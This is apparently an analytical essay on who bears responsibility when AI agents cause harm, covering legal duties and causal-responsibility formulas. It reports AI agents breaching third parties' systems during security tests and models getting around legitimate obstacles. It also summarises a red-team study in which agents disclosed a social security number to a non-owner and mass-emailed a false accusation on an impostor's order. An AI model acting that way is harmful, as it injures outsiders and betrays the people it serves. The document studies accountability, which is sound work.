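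The environment also cannot explain why models behave differently in the same situation. When Anthropic replayed the step at which Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on its next turn only about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always did. This result covers only one turn of one run, and at a similar point in the internal research model's run, Opus 5 almost never held back. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. Google's report that Gemini stopped in all three cases is consistent with these differences between models, but the only evidence for it is Google's own account.

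AISI's runs weaken the defence further, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and Mythos 5 still attacked outsiders. The runs do not refute it, since AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. Anthropic plausibly suggests that a model might believe this too easily because many of its training environments really are simulations, so it may lean towards that conclusion when unsure. If so, the bias came from how the developer trained the model.

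Even if an agent cannot be blamed for a faulty choice, its maker should have to explain how the agent came to make it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. Anthropic released the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable and tests showed only a small decline in alignment. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. Whether the decision was also careless depends on what Anthropic knew at the time. Anthropic says it had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. These findings are Anthropic's own, but they are more credible because they are unflattering, and Anthropic has given the independent evaluator METR access to investigate.

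The makers also owed care in how they ran the tests. A developer that switches off a model's filters relies entirely on containment, so it has more reason to do its own check of the containment. Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have tested the connections beforehand and read the logs more thoroughly. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta about its own containment, how it detects unusual activity, and how it authorises reduced safeguards during tests. Meta answers none of these questions in its statement about Irregular's misconfiguration.

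Gemini stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems, and Google says it learned of the May incidents from Irregular in late July. These points weaken Google's position, reported in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), that it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended.

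## The humans, their roles and their legal duties

People chose the prompts, the network settings and the training behind the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. A person's responsibility for such a choice depends on whether it was their job to make it (role responsibility) and whether that job carries a legal duty (legal responsibility).

### When the owner, the instructor and the victim are different people

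Different people may set up an agent, instruct it and be affected by what it does, as in the study *Agents of Chaos*. Its six agents had their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and they could run commands and edit their own instructions. They used an open-source harness called OpenClaw, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions, but other people could write to it too. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The study was designed to find which failures are possible, so it gives no failure rates.

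In one case, an agent called Jarvis managed the mailbox of its owner, an invented man named Daniel Varga. A researcher who was not the owner mentioned an urgent deadline and asked Jarvis for a list of recent emails, then for their contents. Jarvis had refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, but it now sent the whole email, including that number and a bank account number. It also exposed an exchange containing a personal secret of another researcher, who neither owned the agent nor gave it the instruction.

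The other case took place after the two weeks. A researcher changed her Discord display name to that of another agent's owner and opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of earlier suspicious requests. She told it that a man was planning violence and that it should warn everybody. Within minutes, it emailed the accusation to its full mailing list. The owner had not asked for this, the researcher had no authority to order it, and the accused man had no dealings with the agent.

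The impostor is plainly to blame for the false accusation, but others could also have prevented it. The owner could have put his permanent Discord account number in the agent's instructions, and the makers of OpenClaw could have built in a check of their own. *Agents of Chaos* traces such failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom the agent serves and whom its actions may affect. The agents tended to obey whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully.

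### What each role controls and can know

The table separates seven roles, but one party can hold several of them. The owners in *Agents of Chaos*, for example, both deployed and used their agents.

| Role | What it controls | What it can know in time |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Training, filters and terms of use | How the model behaves in tests, but not everything customers will connect it to |
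| Developer of the agent | The prompt, the tools and the built-in checks | Common dangers such as forged documents, but not the customer's records or staffing |
| Deployer | Permissions, connections and the overseer's workload | Its own suppliers, procedures and past mistakes |
| User | The task and the information supplied with it | What the task is for, but often not how the agent will do it |
| Overseer | Individual decisions to approve or stop | Whatever the screen shows, in the time allowed |
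| Person hired by an agent | Their own act | The task description, but often not the client or the purpose |
| Affected third party | Usually nothing | Usually nothing until the harm has happened |

Nobody has both the model company's knowledge of the model and the deployer's knowledge of the business. In the invoice case, the developer could know that its reader agent does not detect forgeries, and the firm could know that this supplier had never changed its account before. Either fact would have been a reason to telephone the supplier. The developer therefore has a strong duty to warn the firm about the agent's limits, and the firm has a strong duty to ask about them.

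### Developers

The firm in the invoice case would find it difficult to sue the developer in negligence, because it lost only money and courts in English-speaking countries are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. It would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer.

A product liability claim requires a product, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is one. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's overview, cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward in 2025. The court did not decide whether the company was liable.

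California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. None of them can therefore use the simplest version of Matthias's responsibility gap as a defence.

However, the law does not create a new ground for suing. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no careful developer would have expected an agent to act that way. The second argument relies on many of the same facts, so the law is narrower than it sounds. It mainly shifts the dispute to what the developer should have expected, as Thompson's standard would.

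The European Union regulates AI mainly through the AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal purposes. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make automatic logging possible, supply instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. Companies that offer general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to those who build on them.

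The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so these duties would probably not apply to the invoice system even after 2027. Regulators enforce the Act through fines and orders, and it does not itself entitle a victim to compensation.

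The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

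These rules would help someone injured by an agent-controlled machine. They would not let the firm or the supplier in the invoice case recover a lost payment, because only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, or the loss of non-professional data.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, where victims often struggle to show how a specific instance of carelessness affected a specific output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Such claims therefore still depend on the separate laws of the 27 member states.

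### Deployers and users

American law treats an AI agent as a tool of its user, not as a legal agent like an estate agent acting for a landlord. Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, which classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A firm that deploys an AI agent therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing, as an employer sometimes can about an employee, that the agent was acting for its own purposes.

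A company that supplies AI can still be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a vendor of hiring software was the employer's agent and so could be liable for discrimination. The claim is against the company, not its software, so it is compatible with the Restatement.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay roughly 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result.

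Calling the agent an instrument helps less when it is unclear who was using it. The impostor in *Agents of Chaos* gave the order to send the accusation, but the owner had set up the agent and left it running. A court could treat the impostor as the author of the accusation and ask separately whether the owner was careless to let the agent accept a display name as proof of identity. The second question is about how the owner set up the agent, so it falls under negligence, not agency law.

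An agent can also commit its deployer to a contract, and clicking "I agree" is probably enough to do so. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Dickinson Wright explains that, under the act, contracts formed by "electronic agents" can bind a company even if no human reviewed them.

Under the EU's AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties take effect on the same postponed dates as the provider's.

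Users have fewer duties. When an employee gives an agent a task at work, the employer is usually liable for the result, and the AI Act exempts people who use AI for personal purposes from the deployer's duties. Ordinary criminal law applies to users who intend harm. Responsibility is harder to assign when a user sets a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes holding users strictly liable where the risk is common knowledge, and reserving offences that require intent for those who knowingly get around a model's safeguards. This would give users a reason to be careful, but its scope depends on what counts as common knowledge, since the developer usually learns of a new risk long before the public does.

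### Terms that make the customer "solely responsible"

Developers can also try to pass liability to deployers by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that an unnamed leading provider updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" when the provider's AI makes a mistake.

Such a term could settle most of the dispute between the two companies. If the developer's contract in the invoice case included it, the firm would probably bear the 40,000 dollars, unless the developer had misled the firm or a court found the term unfair. The argument for the term is reasonable when the mistake depends on permissions that only the customer could set, but much weaker when the developer knew of a fault that the customer had no way to find.

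The supplier never signed that contract, so the term cannot take away any claim the supplier has against the developer. The Product Liability Directive also bars manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. Such a term therefore affects who finally pays more often than whom the victim can sue. It can still hurt victims indirectly, because a small deployer that has accepted all the liability may be unable to pay.

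In the United States, the proposed AI LEAD Act would limit such terms. The bill has separate sections on developer and deployer liability and a title on "unconscionable liability limitations" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*). It would also classify AI systems as products, which would settle the question that the Florida court faced in *Garcia* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

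### The overseer and the moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the human closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

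One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and much of the early blame fell on them. They formally controlled the reactor, but the control room's designers had determined what the operators could know about it.

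The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 is a harder case. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she crossed a road in Arizona, while the safety driver, the only person in the car, was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver's distraction was the probable cause, but that Uber had also assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention to automation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

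The driver had a brake and a duty to watch the road, so she was partly to blame. The case still resembles a moral crumple zone because only she received a criminal penalty, although investigators had also faulted the company that designed her job. An investigation should therefore not end when it finds that the overseer made a mistake.

Experiments with decision aids support this caution. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice. The computer was usually, but not always, right. People who had it missed events that it failed to point out, and did worse on the monitoring task than people without it. They also followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

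The design of the check can reduce this problem. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice. Only adding an explanation to the advice worked less well. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a company that chooses its approval screen by how much employees like it may choose a less effective one.

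The overseer also needs to know something that the system does not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse. Most of these experiments tested single decisions rather than long runs by agents, but the finding fits the invoice case. A clerk who sees only the invoice and the proposed payment has no advantage over the payment agent, so the clerk needs another source of information, such as a telephone call to the supplier.

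Approval is therefore most valuable when it is rare and when the overseer has independent information, has enough time, and can refuse without penalty. The AI Act partly reflects this. It will require providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. A deployer that gave overseers five seconds for each approval would struggle to argue that it had provided the "necessary support". But the Act sets no maximum number of approvals, so regulators and courts would have to decide how many are too many.

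### People whom an agent hires

In criminal law, someone who commits a crime through a person unaware of it is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. Lawyers call the unaware person an innocent agent. If a courier collects a stranger's suitcase because a thief claimed to own it, only the thief has stolen it.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* examines what happens when an AI agent takes the thief's place. The worker is innocent because they don't know about the crime, the AI agent cannot be guilty because the law does not recognize it as having a mind, and the user may have asked only for something lawful. In that case, nobody is guilty under the rule about innocent agents. This is a gap in criminal law, although negligence claims against the user or the developer remain possible.

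The paper proposes holding hired workers, like users, strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. This seems unfair because, as Mehta found, workers cannot see whether a client is a person or a program, and the payment for a small task is unlikely to cover the cost of investigating it. A duty to refuse plainly suspicious tasks would be more reasonable, because it would depend on what the worker could see. The worker who stayed at home and falsely confirmed the supplier's new account would have no excuse under either rule.

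### Third parties with a claim

Affected third parties have few duties, but the rest of the law matters more to them than to anyone else. The supplier in the invoice case, for example, delivered its goods and has not been paid.

American courts dealt with forged payment details long before companies used AI agents. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2014), fraudsters got into the email accounts of a buyer and a seller of trucks and sent the buyer false bank details. The court made the buyer bear the loss of about $570,000 because the buyer had been in a better position to discover the fraud. The new details named a different bank and account than before, and a telephone call would have exposed the fraud. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a federal appeals court sent a similar dispute back for a trial to decide how much each side was at fault.

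The same reasoning would probably make the firm in the invoice case pay its supplier a second time. A change of account was the warning sign in *Arrow*, and the firm's agents ignored the same sign. The firm could have a stronger case if the supplier had carelessly let the forger into its email. Neither argument requires a court to decide what kind of thing an AI agent is.

A third party hacked by an agent is in a weaker position. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking, lets victims sue if they lose at least 5,000 dollars, but they must generally prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Dickinson Wright notes that this is difficult to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

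Two lawsuits against OpenAI may test other legal routes. A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition, and argues that a company cannot escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting that suit and cites its published technical report, its decision to slow development, and a model it held back. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

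### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to deal with the problem of intent. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop such conduct.

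The rule for developers is clearer because it depends on what the company knew and did. It would fit the security tests described earlier, in which developers had switched off filters on models they knew could hack. The rule for operators is harder to apply because recklessness normally means knowingly taking a serious risk, and it is not obvious what this means for software. If the rule depends on the agent's conduct, a court will need a standard for how a careful agent behaves. If it depends on the operator's state of mind, an operator that never checked its agent's logs might benefit from not knowing what the agent did.

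The bill is not law, and Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's call for new AI rules as at odds with much of his party and the White House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the balance in Congress will change when the new Congress meets in January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

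### Agents that meet during a run

Most of these rules assume that one company builds a system, another puts it to work, and both can be identified beforehand. Suppose the payment agent cannot confirm the new account. It finds a second company's verification agent in a public directory and asks it to check. That agent passes the question to the agent of a third company, which the firm has never heard of, and the third company's agent wrongly confirms the account.

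The firm may still have a contract with the second company, because its agent may have accepted the terms of service on its behalf. If those terms make the customer "solely responsible", the firm may have given up most of its claim without any human reading them. The firm has no contract with the third company.

European law has a similar gap. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with the companies that supply its tools and components, but the provider can't do this for suppliers the agent chooses later. The Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component became part of the product under the main manufacturer's control. A court might find that this covers every agent the payment agent was designed to consult, or none of them. In California, none of the three companies could argue in its defense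 that its AI had acted autonomously, but each could argue that the others were at fault.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would forbid the provider of a user's agent from handing authority to other agents without the user's specific consent, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. The provider would also have to act prudently, keep records that the user can review, and accept duties of loyalty that no contract could waive. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner introduced the bill in July.

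A rule on consent would at least ensure that somebody had decided to involve the third company. But if an agent consults a dozen others in an hour, the user will get a dozen consent requests, and the evidence on approval gives little reason to expect a careful answer to each. Letting the user set limits in advance, such as a list of acceptable companies, would work better. The bill would in any case miss most business systems, since it concerns agents that act for users on large online platforms. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the threshold for a large platform as 50 million American customers or subscribers.

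### How courts divide fault

Courts have long divided fault among defendants, so they can handle a case with several builders and deployers without finding a single culprit.

In 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The driver had taken his eyes off the road to look for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla, so Tesla owed a third of the $129 million in compensation. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The jury had no formula for the percentages, but it considered the driver, as overseer, and Tesla, as developer, together, and held Tesla partly responsible despite the driver's obvious mistake.

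Where liability is joint, a claimant can recover the full amount from any one liable defendant, which must then seek contributions from the others. This suits victims of agentic systems because they do not have to measure each company's share. The Product Liability Directive applies this rule when several companies are liable for the same damage.

Courts can sometimes hold defendants liable even when the claimant cannot show which of them caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one shot hit a third man in the eye. He could not prove whose shot it was, so the Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable unless one could show that he had not caused the injury. A court could treat two companies the same way if both were careless with the agents they supplied and, because their logs were missing, nobody could tell which agent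 had introduced a false account number.

These precedents show that the law can handle shared fault, but they are less helpful in cases like the chain of verification agents. Both hunters were in court, and the judges had already found both of them careless. The firm would first have to identify the third company, which may be in another country, and then show that the company owed a duty to a customer it had never dealt with. It would also need logs from all three companies and an expert to interpret them. For a loss of 40,000 dollars, that could easily cost more than the firm would recover.

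## Calculating each part's contribution to an outcome

The Miami jury that assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla had no formula for its percentages. Computer scientists have proposed several that could produce such figures. They measure causal responsibility, or how much an outcome depended on what a component or party did, and some also account for what the party knew. None measures moral or legal responsibility, although their inventors often use the words "responsibility" and "blame".

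Two versions of the invoice case show how much the formulas disagree.

- **Three missed checks.** The reader agent does not flag that the account is new, the payment agent does not compare it with past payments, and the clerk does not telephone the supplier. Any one of these checks would have stopped the payment.
- **Two payment orders.** The firm runs two payment agents from different companies, and both act on the forged invoice. The bank's software receives their orders in the same batch, recognises them as duplicates and makes one payment. Either order would have been enough.

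The but-for test gives only a yes (1) or a no (0). Each missed check scores 1, because making that check would have saved the money. Each payment order scores 0, because the other order would have gone through anyway. By this test, the loss therefore has three causes in the version with the missed checks and none in the version with the payment orders.

### Causal models

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with duplicate causes by modeling how events depend on one another and then defining "cause" within that model. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) illustrates the method with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could have started.

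A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. For the missed checks, let R, P and C be 1 if the reader agent, the payment agent and the clerk missed their checks, and let L be 1 if the firm loses the money. Then

L = min(R, P, C),

so the firm loses the money only if all three are 1. For the payment orders, let A and B be 1 if each agent sent its order. Then

L = max(A, B),

so one order is enough. The equations work in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. Setting A and B to 0 makes L 0, but recovering the money afterwards would not unsend the orders.

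To find out what would have happened if the clerk had telephoned, an investigator sets C to 0, changes nothing else and recalculates L. This is called an intervention. In both models, the arrival of the forged invoice is exogenous, which means that its value is determined outside the model. Only variables whose values are determined within a model can be causes, so the forgery cannot be a cause of the loss in either one.

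Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, an act caused an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some way of setting the other variables, called a contingency, under which the outcome depends on the act. The contingency must not prevent the outcome while the act is in place, even if events between the act and the outcome keep their actual values.
3. The supposed cause contains nothing superfluous. "Ordering the payment and logging the time" fails this condition if ordering the payment was enough.

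Both payment orders now count as causes, because the loss would have depended on either agent's order if the other agent had sent nothing.

The details of the model can change this result. Suppose agent A's order arrived a second earlier, so the bank carried it out and rejected agent B's. Most people would say that only agent A's order caused the payment. Halpern discusses the same problem using two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the model records only who threw, both throws count as causes. If it also has variables for whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts, because Billy's rock did not hit it. The investigator of the invoice would likewise need a variable for which order the bank carried out.

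Halpern and Pearl have revised their definition more than once. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) uses the latest version, in which a contingency can only hold other variables at their actual values. Under this version, the two payment orders together are a cause, but neither is a cause alone.

Kerkhove and colleagues apply it to a car with an obstacle detector, a driving assistant and a distracted human driver. The detector reports an obstacle, the assistant brakes, and the car doesn't crash. It would have crashed if either the detector or the assistant had been switched off, so each is a but-for cause of the safe outcome. They also prove that a group of agents caused an outcome exactly when the group could have prevented it, provided everyone else behaved as the model predicts.

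The proof depends on separating variables that agents control from those that belong to the environment. In the example, braking is the driver's action, but the driver's attention belongs to the environment. The model therefore cannot represent looking up from a phone as a choice the driver could have made. The case against the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash was mostly about that choice.

### Degree of responsibility

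The Halpern–Pearl definition makes each act either a cause or not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), add a number to it:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the result was 11 to 0, five other people would have had to switch before one more vote could change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

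Each of the three missed checks was decisive, so each has a degree of 1. For the payment orders, the investigator must remove one order before the other becomes decisive, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. This improves on the but-for test, which gave both orders 0.

The degrees indicate how close each party came to controlling the outcome alone. They add up to 3 for the missed checks and to 1 for the payment orders, so a court could not use them directly as shares to divide 40,000 dollars.

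The same checks can have different degrees of responsibility for a success and for a failure. If all three checks had been made, each would have had a degree of 1/3 for saving the money, because the other two would have had to fail before it mattered. When all three are missed, each failure has a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest treating low degrees as a sign that a system can tolerate faults. That makes sense while the checks are working, but once all three have been missed, a developer cannot argue that its missed check mattered only a third as much as if it had been the only one.

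Chockler and Halpern's results also depend on the model. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her degree of responsibility is 1/2 in the simple model and 1 in the more detailed one. The detailed model also gives 1/2 if the investigator rules out a situation in which Billy's accurate throw misses. In the invoice case, agent A's earlier order could have a degree of 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the investigator may consider a case where the bank ignores the only order it received.

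They define the degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected before acting:

degree of blame = sum, over the situations the party thought possible, of (probability × degree of responsibility).

In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all the rifles were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

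Suppose the clerk believed that one invoice in a thousand was forged, and that nobody else would catch a forgery. The clerk's degree of blame for not telephoning would be 0.001. A lawyer could argue that the clerk should have known that a changed account raises the chance to one in twenty, which would make the degree of blame 0.05. Chockler and Halpern allow either calculation and let the court decide which beliefs to use.

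Both figures are low because forgeries are rare. By this definition, someone who knowingly takes a small risk with other people's lives also has little blame if someone dies. The number measures the risk a party took, which is relevant to blame but not the same thing. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definition leaves out a person's intentions and alternatives, and that both seem necessary for moral judgements.

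### Shapley shares

Parties that have to divide a loss need shares that add up to the whole loss, which the Shapley value provides. According to *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), the method dates from 1953, and researchers have since used it to assign credit to machine-learning agents and to price training data.

Imagine that the parties start out behaving properly, then switch one at a time to what they actually did. Each party's contribution is the harm added when it switches. Since the order affects the result, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

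φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of parties, and the sum covers every group S that does not include party i. The value v(S) is the harm when the parties in S act as they did and everyone else behaves properly. The fraction containing factorials is the proportion of orderings of the parties in which exactly the members of S come before party i.

With three missed checks, the three parties can switch in six possible sequences, and the money is lost only when the last party switches. The clerk is last in two of the six, so the clerk's share is 1/3, and so is each agent's. With two payment orders, the agent that switches first causes the whole loss. Each agent is first in one of the two possible sequences, so each gets 1/2. These shares do not change if agent A's payment order arrives a second earlier, because v depends only on whether the money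 is lost, not on which payment order the bank carried out.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the calculation to cases that involve chance. In one example, two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in snow. Vehicle 1 fails to stop 20% of the time when it brakes, and vehicle 2 fails 60% of the time. Neither brakes, and they crash. The table shows the probability of a crash for each combination of braking and not braking.

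| Vehicles that do not brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither (both brake) | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Vehicle 1 only | 0.6 |
| Vehicle 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The shares are

vehicle 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

vehicle 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The vehicles' shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that would have existed even if both vehicles had braked, so it is assigned to neither. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up to the avoidable part of the risk and that parties who contribute equally get equal shares.

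Vehicle 1 has the larger share because its brakes were better, so its decision not to use them made more difference. This is a reasonable judgement about the braking decision, but it can hide an earlier fault. If vehicle 1 had no working brakes, the same calculation would give it a share of 0, because its decision could not have affected anything. The calculation would include whoever sent the vehicle out without brakes only if the model included the decision to send it out.

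A share can also be negative. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide a team's score among its language-model agents, and a negative value means that an agent made the team perform worse. In a calculation about harm, a negative share would go to a party whose conduct made the harm less likely, such as a bank that did a check nobody had required.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Three parties can be combined in 8 ways, ten in 1,024 and twenty in more than a million. With language-model agents, each combination must also be run several times. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* uses a version of the formula for very large populations, but it explains patterns in their behavior rather than failures.

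*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines Shapley values with methods for inferring causes, on the grounds that models that only read a log often confuse symptoms with causes. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead avoids reruns by looking for contributions in the actual trace, where agents produce content and others pass it on or reuse it. This would take much less computation, but it seems poorly suited to omissions. In the example of the three missed checks, the clerk never made the telephone call, so the trace contains no text from it.

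### Agents that react to one another

The invoice models so far treat each act as fixed, but agents often choose later actions in response to earlier ones, and without seeing everything. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends causal models to such cases. In these processes, several agents act over a series of steps. Each agent sees only part of the situation and has a policy, a rule that sets the probability of each action given what the agent knows.

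Triantafyllou and colleagues examine what would have happened in a particular run if one action had been different. They rewrite every chance event as a fixed function of hidden noise, keep the noise the same, change the action and let the agents respond according to their policies.

Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that older definitions of a cause go wrong when agents respond to each other's actions. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard had no real control over the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition counts only the assassin's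 action as a cause.

In another example, a persistent assassin poisons a glass of water, and would have poisoned it a minute later if he hadn't already done so. Preventing the death requires changing two actions, so Chockler and Halpern's method gives him a degree of responsibility of 1/2. An assassin who would have tried only once gets 1. The same problem arises with a payment agent whose harness would have sent a second order if the first had failed. The agent's degree would fall by half simply because it was more persistent.

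Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own later reactions out of the count. Their formula also averages over all the causes in which the agent took part, whereas the older method uses only the cause that gives the highest value:

degree of responsibility = Σ (b × m/k) ÷ Σ b.

For each cause, m is the number of the agent's actions in that cause, and k is the total number of actions that would have to change, apart from the agent's own reactions. The weight b sets how much that cause counts. Both kinds of assassin now get a degree of 1. The degrees of different agents still don't have to add up to 1.

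The researchers tested the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. The agents on one team followed simple fixed rules, while their opponents played partly at random. The researchers analyzed 250 games that the agents' team did not win. In games with six rounds, the two agents took 12 actions in all. In at least half of these games, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly counted two or more actions as parts of causes instead of reactions, and the but-for test did so for three or more. In the games with the largest changes, correcting these errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the method. The researchers also wrote the rules that the older definitions violated, so the experiment shows that the choice of definition matters but not that theirs is right.

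In one five-round game that ended in a draw, the software found 19 ways the agents could have won by changing their actions. Some weightings gave most of the responsibility to one agent. As the weighting took in more detail about the alternatives, most of the responsibility shifted to that agent's teammate, even though the cards, the policies and the list of causes stayed the same.

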